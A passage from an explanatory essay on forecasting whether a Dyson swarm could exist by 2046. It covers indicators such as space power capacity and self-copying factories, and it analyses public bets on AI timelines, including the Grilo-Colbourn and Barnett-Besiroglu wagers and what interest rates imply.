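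| A factory that copies itself off Earth | None | A copy that makes another copy, with almost nothing sent from Earth |

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research told Patel that he expects full automation of AI research around 2030 or 2031. His median estimate for AI that beats all humans on the job is around 2033. If he is right, indicators for robots and factories should start to change in the 2030s, early enough to help people revise a forecast for 2046.

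Each physical sign can mislead if a question is worded loosely. For example, output of humanoid robots already doubles every six months, but from a tiny base, and a wartime government could match that pace for a while by drawing on other industries. The robot question therefore needs a minimum number, several years of growth and a rule about who does the building.

Forecasts of mass to orbit should count the cargo that rockets actually delivered. SpaceX's glossary defines this separately from "launch payload mass", a theoretical capacity calculated by simulation. Delivered cargo would become a less useful measure once factories on the Moon or Mercury made most of their own material.

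The self-copying factory is the most informative sign and the hardest to define. A 1,000-tonne factory that makes 99% of its own mass still needs ten tonnes of imported parts for every copy. Supplying them is easy at first, but after 20 doublings there would be a million factories, and the next doubling would need over ten million tonnes of parts, ten times what SpaceX hopes to launch in a year. A question should therefore ask how many tonnes of parts each copy imports and what they are, because a percentage alone doesn't show how much must be shipped.

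Power capacity in space is the simplest sign to connect to the deadline, because you can count back from the end of 2046. The dates below assume that this capacity doubles at a constant rate until it reaches 1% of the Sun's output.

| Power capacity off Earth | Latest date, doubling every 3 months | Latest date, doubling every 1.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 25 megawatts, about today's level | September 2032 | November 2039 |
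| 1 gigawatt | January 2034 | July 2040 |
| 250 gigawatts, SpaceX's full constellation | January 2036 | July 2041 |
| 100 terawatts | March 2038 | August 2042 |
| A millionth of the Sun's output | September 2043 | May 2045 |

SpaceX's licence gives it until 2040 to finish its million satellites. If it took that long and nobody else built anything larger, a swarm by 2046 would need a doubling time well under three months. Missing one of these dates wouldn't prove that a swarm is impossible, since growth could speed up later, but anyone still predicting a swarm would have to defend a faster doubling time.

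Forecasters can make each sign more useful by stating in advance how likely a swarm is if the sign appears by a certain date, and how likely it is if the sign doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a swarm by 2046 a 12% chance if a self-copying factory is running by 2035, and a 0.2% chance if not. If their overall estimate is 1%, they must also think there is about a 7% chance of such a factory by 2035. If they disagree with that 7%, they have to change at least one of the other three numbers.

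## Betting on a claim that would change the value of money

People who doubt a bold forecast often ask the forecaster to bet on it. A bet makes both sides write down what they mean, and the loser has to pay. But anyone who expects a Dyson swarm by 2046 also expects AI to have transformed the economy well before then, so the winnings might be worth very little.

### Why an ordinary bet fails

Suppose a believer and a sceptic each stake €1,000 on whether a Dyson swarm will exist at the end of 2046, when the bet is due. If there is no swarm, the sceptic's winnings will probably still buy things. If there is one, the believer wins in a world where machines make nearly everything, the currency may no longer exist, or nobody is left to pay.

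Longer odds help only up to a point. Let p be the believer's probability, and let v be the value of a euro after the event, compared with a euro if the event doesn't happen. For each euro staked, the believer needs to win at least

(1 − p) / (p × v) euros.

Someone who gives the event a 50% chance and thinks money would then keep a thousandth of its value needs odds of 1,000 to 1 to break even. The sceptic would have to promise €1 million against a €1,000 stake, and still be able to pay it after the event. If the believer expects money to become worthless, no payout would make the bet worthwhile.

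### Paying the believer first

The usual solution is for the sceptic to pay now and the believer to repay a larger sum at the deadline if the event hasn't happened. The economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky have a bet like this on whether the world will end by 1 January 2030.

Let the repayment be k times the stake after T years, and let s be the chance that the believer repays. If the sceptic could invest the stake at a return of r a year, the bet is better on average when

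k × s > (1 + r)^T.

A believer who gives the event a 50% chance expects to repay only half the time, so a promise to repay double looks as if it costs nothing. But the believer could also borrow the stake from a bank at an interest rate of b. If the event would wipe out debts, as extinction surely would, the believer repays the bank only if the event doesn't happen, which is also the only case in which the sceptic gets anything. For each euro received, the expected repayments are

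(1 − p) × k for the bet,

(1 − p) × (1 + b)^T for the loan.

The believer's probability cancels out. Whether it is 10% or 90%, the bet is cheaper than the loan only if k is below (1 + b)^T. Both sides therefore gain only when

(1 + r)^T / s < k < (1 + b)^T.

A bet might, for example, have a €10,000 stake and last five years. The sceptic can earn 5% a year after inflation, and the believer would have to pay 10% a year after inflation to borrow.

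| Chance that the believer repays | Least the sceptic should accept | Most the believer should promise | Can both gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | €12,763 | €16,105 | Yes |
| 90% | €14,181 | €16,105 | Yes |
| 80% | €15,954 | €16,105 | Barely |
| 75% | €17,017 | €16,105 | No |

If the chance of repayment falls below about 79%, there is no deal to make. The sceptic is effectively a lender competing with banks that charge the borrower 10% interest, and the banks may have good reasons for charging that much.

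Collateral doesn't solve this. If the believer locks up the full repayment in advance, the sceptic is safe, but the believer has less money to spend than before the bet.

The cancellation depends on debts disappearing. If AI transforms the economy and the banks survive, a borrower still owes the loan, but a believer who took the bet owes nothing. The bet is then worth more than the loan to someone who thinks the event likely, so they can sensibly promise to repay more.

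A bet on a swarm is also risky for the sceptic. In the middle column of the earlier worked example, self-copying industry has a 16.5% chance of working by the end of 2037, but a finished swarm has only a 1% chance by the end of 2046. That leaves a 15.5% chance that self-copying industry works but the swarm isn't finished in time, so the sceptic wins the bet in an economy that may have changed radically. Linking the repayment to prices would protect the sceptic against inflation, but not against money going out of use.

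### Grilo's offers to Kokotajlo

Vasco Grilo and Daniel Kokotajlo discussed much of this reasoning in January 2025, in the replies to Habryka's dialogue. Grilo was the commenter who used Kokotajlo's forecast to calculate a 31.6-fold rise in energy use by 2027. He offered an even bet of €10,000 on whether the published figure would be above or below that, and would give any winnings to animal welfare projects.

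His figure is the square root of 1,000, because 2027 is halfway between 2023 and Kokotajlo's median of 2031. But Kokotajlo expected a late take-off, not steady growth. If energy use were flat until the end of 2028 and 1,000 times higher by the end of 2031, it would double every 3.6 months over those three years, and energy use in 2027 would look normal.

Grilo said he was flexible and asked for Kokotajlo's median forecast of energy use in 2027. He added that a refusal might suggest Kokotajlo was worried about losing €10,000 in a world where money still mattered. But their medians were the same, so they had nothing to bet on. Kokotajlo thought energy use could be much higher in 2027 only if AI arrived far sooner than he expected, and in that case they probably wouldn't be around to settle a bet.

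Grilo then proposed a bet on superintelligence, using a Metaculus question's definition. He would pay €10,000 if it arrived by the end of 2028, and Kokotajlo would pay the same if it didn't. Kokotajlo thought this was better, but he would be risking money before AGI to win money after it, when he would value it much less. He brought up the usual way around this, in which he would receive $10,000 upfront and pay back $20,000 in 2028 if he lost, but asked why he would do that when he could get a cheap loan.

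Kokotajlo had already made several such bets, worth about $1,000 in total. He said making them hadn't been rational and he had only wanted to prove he was serious. When Grilo asked whether he had also borrowed on the strength of his views, he said this was why his family hadn't paid off its student loans, and that he had financed his car for as long as possible. He hadn't looked into larger loans.

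Grilo worked out how long he could wait for a bet to turn €10,000 into €20,000. With a 90% chance of winning, the €20,000 was worth €18,000 to him, which beat investing the €10,000 at 5% a year if the deadline was within 12 years. If donations also did 5% less good each year, the limit fell to six years. He also expected shares to do better than in the past, so he wanted a deadline no later than about 2028. He conceded that Kokotajlo would be better off with a loan on those terms.

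The concession was right. Doubling the stake over 12 years costs the believer 5.9% a year after inflation, which might be competitive with a bank loan, but doubling it over the four years to the end of 2028 costs 19% a year.

Grilo offered another even bet on the Metaculus question. Other readers said the wording of such bets meant Kokotajlo could be right and still lose. A superintelligence might exist in 2027 without anyone recognising it as one until 2030, or Metaculus might close or rewrite the question. Kokotajlo said he was leaning against Grilo's offer because he would be giving up money in expectation to prove a belief he had already paid to prove, but he remained open to any bet that would benefit him.

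### Three bets people made

Grilo had already found someone who would accept a doubled repayment, as he describes in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024). He gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, in January 2028. Colbourn thought AGI was at most five years away and about 90% likely to kill everyone. Grilo put the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year.

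Grilo calculated that he would come out ahead if he received at least 60% of the promised money, since his investments would otherwise have grown by about 20%. For Colbourn, the terms amount to borrowing at 21% a year after inflation. Commenters told him a loan would be cheaper. He replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income, but he could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%. At that rate he would have owed about €14,200, and even at 15% about €16,700.

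He bet mainly to show how seriously he took the risk. He also thought €10,000 for PauseAI in 2024 would do far more good than €20,000 in 2028. The bet is therefore good evidence that he is sincere, but it doesn't reliably show what probability he would act on in private.

The bet's wording is admirably simple, because the survival of the person who owes the money proves that the event hasn't happened. It specifies the month, the price index and a charity to receive the money if Grilo dies. Its weak point is enforcement. When other people offered Colbourn similar bets, he couldn't find a good way to guarantee payment, and he had heard that a contract secured on his house probably wouldn't hold up.

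Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022), avoided the problem of worthless winnings by betting on milestones well short of AGI. They listed seven:

- four test results, in academic knowledge, competition maths, programming and the International Mathematical Olympiad;
- a training run costing about a billion dollars or using an equivalent amount of computing;
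- a robot that could load and unload a dishwasher at close to human speed;
- a self-driving Tesla that made fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

They would win if no more than one of the seven happened in time. Tomás B. bet $500 against their $500 with a deadline of 1 January 2026, and Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against their $500 with a 2030 deadline. Matthew Barnett conceded in March 2023, Tamay Besiroglu, who later co-founded Mechanize with Erdil, conceded in December, and both paid.

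Barnett himself judged the milestones harshly. He had taken other people's word that the maths test was hard, but when he downloaded it, he estimated that about 80% of the problems needed only routine methods. The programming test accepted some wrong answers. The existing trend in computing power would have met the training milestone without any acceleration. The driving milestone's 100,000 miles is less than most people drive in a lifetime. He still thought they were right about the dishwasher milestone.

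He concludes that anyone wording a bet should examine the test itself and extrapolate its trend before staking money on it. About three years after the offer, one reader noted that AI had passed the tests of maths and other academic skills, but not yet those involving the robot and the car. Forecasts for information technology and physical technology have diverged in the same way before.

Conceding early also left it unclear when the written conditions were met. In an early 2025 copy of Manifold's market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, over a year after both had conceded, traders still gave the pair an 8% chance of winning the 2026 bet.

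The bet revealed less about the larger disagreement than its result suggests. The post that provoked it had given a chance of over 30% to extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years, but anyone betting on the milestones in the 2030 bet needed to be at least 75% sure of them. A reader could therefore agree with the post and still refuse the bet. Barnett took the other side although he thought he would probably lose, because the odds made it worthwhile. By 2023 his median date for AI radically transforming human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047, still much later than the post implied.

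Kokotajlo won a bet against Cole Wyeth, a LessWrong user who expected AI's progress on long tasks to stall. The bet was on whether AI would, by 2027, succeed half the time at tasks that take people eight hours, as measured by METR. Wyeth conceded after METR scored Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, and Kokotajlo asked him to give the money to the charity GiveDirectly and send a photo of the receipt.

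Of the three bets, this one was the best designed for learning something. An outside organisation published the score, the bet was settled while money still mattered, and both men had said beforehand that the result would change their minds. Wyeth then wrote that he considered very short timelines more likely than not, though he said the score wasn't his main reason.

The threshold was close to the limit of what METR could measure. According to *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, an essay by a METR employee, the test had only 19 software tasks estimated to take people longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. The bettors might have had no agreed way to resolve a bet on a threshold of several weeks. Another LessWrong user had warned that a model could pass the eight-hour tests without being able to replace an engineer for a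 day, so the bet's outcome showed more about performance on the benchmark than about the ability to do an engineer's work.

### What a refusal shows

Sincere believers and bluffers both have good reasons to refuse most of these bets. Suppose 90% of sincere believers and 95% of bluffers would refuse a particular bet. If you thought the forecaster was equally likely to be either, a refusal should lower your confidence in their sincerity only from 50% to 49%, while an acceptance would raise it to 67%.

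Those percentages are invented, but they show why people learn more from the rare acceptance than from the usual refusal. Even an acceptance can mislead if the person is betting for publicity. One commenter on Grilo's post thought it slightly bad to make losing bets in public to promote a cause, because it makes bets harder to interpret as evidence of belief.

Few people took Barnett and Besiroglu's offer, even though the terms turned out to favour the takers heavily. One reader wondered whether this meant that people on LessWrong did not fully believe what they said. Barnett thought it more likely that hardly anyone had checked how easy the tests were.

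Sceptics also refuse these bets. One who put the chance of AGI within seven years at well under 0.1% still wouldn't pay a believer in advance, because he would be lending money for seven years to a stranger in another country with no way to collect. It would be unfair to infer from his refusal that he expected AGI.

Refusing a bet means more when the bet would settle soon, the stake is small, and the terms follow from something the forecaster has said. Someone who predicts ten million working robots by 2030 but won't bet on at least five million, at even odds and with a trusted judge, should explain why.

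### Other ways to back a forecast

Kokotajlo was looking for alternatives years before Grilo approached him. In *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines?* (kokotajlod, 2020), he suggested paying someone with longer timelines up front. In return, that person would promise to publicly admit he had been right and give him a platform if they later came to share his view. He also suggested paying a sceptic to discuss timelines with him for two hours.

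A public admission would help him while there was still time to influence events, when he would value it most. It doesn't depend on a functioning currency, but the other person has to change their mind and say so, and they can avoid losing the bet by never admitting it.

A reply on LessWrong, also headed *is this a good way to bet on short timelines*, proposes staking shares of wealth instead of fixed sums. For example, the sceptic gives the believer 1% of their wealth if the event happens, and the believer gives the sceptic 2% if it doesn't. If both are equally rich, the believer gains on average when the event is more than two-thirds likely. The bet could work even after prices and currencies had changed completely, if people still owned things and kept their promises. It would be useless after extinction, and measuring someone's wealth is already hard today.

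Giving the winnings to charity makes default less tempting and lets people bet without seeming greedy. The website Long Bets also collects both stakes at the start and gives everything to charity when the bet ends. This prevents default but ties up the money for the whole period, which would be twenty years for a bet on a swarm. The arrangement also doesn't help a believer who thinks charities need the money before AGI.

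Agreed updates, like the one between Kokotajlo and Erdil, involve no payment. They seem the most useful arrangement for a claim about 2046, because two people can repeat them every year or two with new tests, and the loser revises an opinion instead of paying €10,000. They work only between people who trust each other to report their beliefs honestly.

Believers can also buy shares in companies that would profit from AI. Shares can rise years before AGI arrives, so buyers can spend the gains while money is still useful. But shares can also rise because chatbots sell well, which is little evidence that AI will build a Dyson swarm, and they can fall even if AGI is coming.

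### What long-term interest rates imply

Kokotajlo's cheap loan exists because lenders don't share his forecast. Anyone who thought money or borrowers might disappear before a debt fell due would charge more for lending. If the chance of this happening within T years is p, a lender needs to raise the interest rate by roughly

(1 − p)^(−1/T) − 1.

Over twenty years, a 50% chance adds about 3.5 percentage points a year to interest rates. People who expect to be much richer also have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which raises rates further. In the simplest economic models, the interest rate after inflation rises by about one point for every extra point of expected growth in spending. If most investors expected growth of 30% a year to start soon, long-term rates would be far above familiar mortgage rates.

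Low long-term rates are therefore some evidence that investors as a group expect neither such growth nor an early end to the world. But they may not have thought about it. Those who do expect one or the other may own too little to move the market, and rates also respond to inflation, government borrowing and central banks. If investors changed their minds, new borrowers would have to pay higher rates, so someone who had already borrowed at a fixed rate would gain well before AGI arrived.

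Interest rates are nearly useless as evidence about whether a Dyson swarm itself will be built. Even if its arrival would make every bond worthless, a 1% chance of that by 2046 would raise the annual rate on a twenty-year loan by only about 0.05 percentage points, far too little to notice among the other things that move it.
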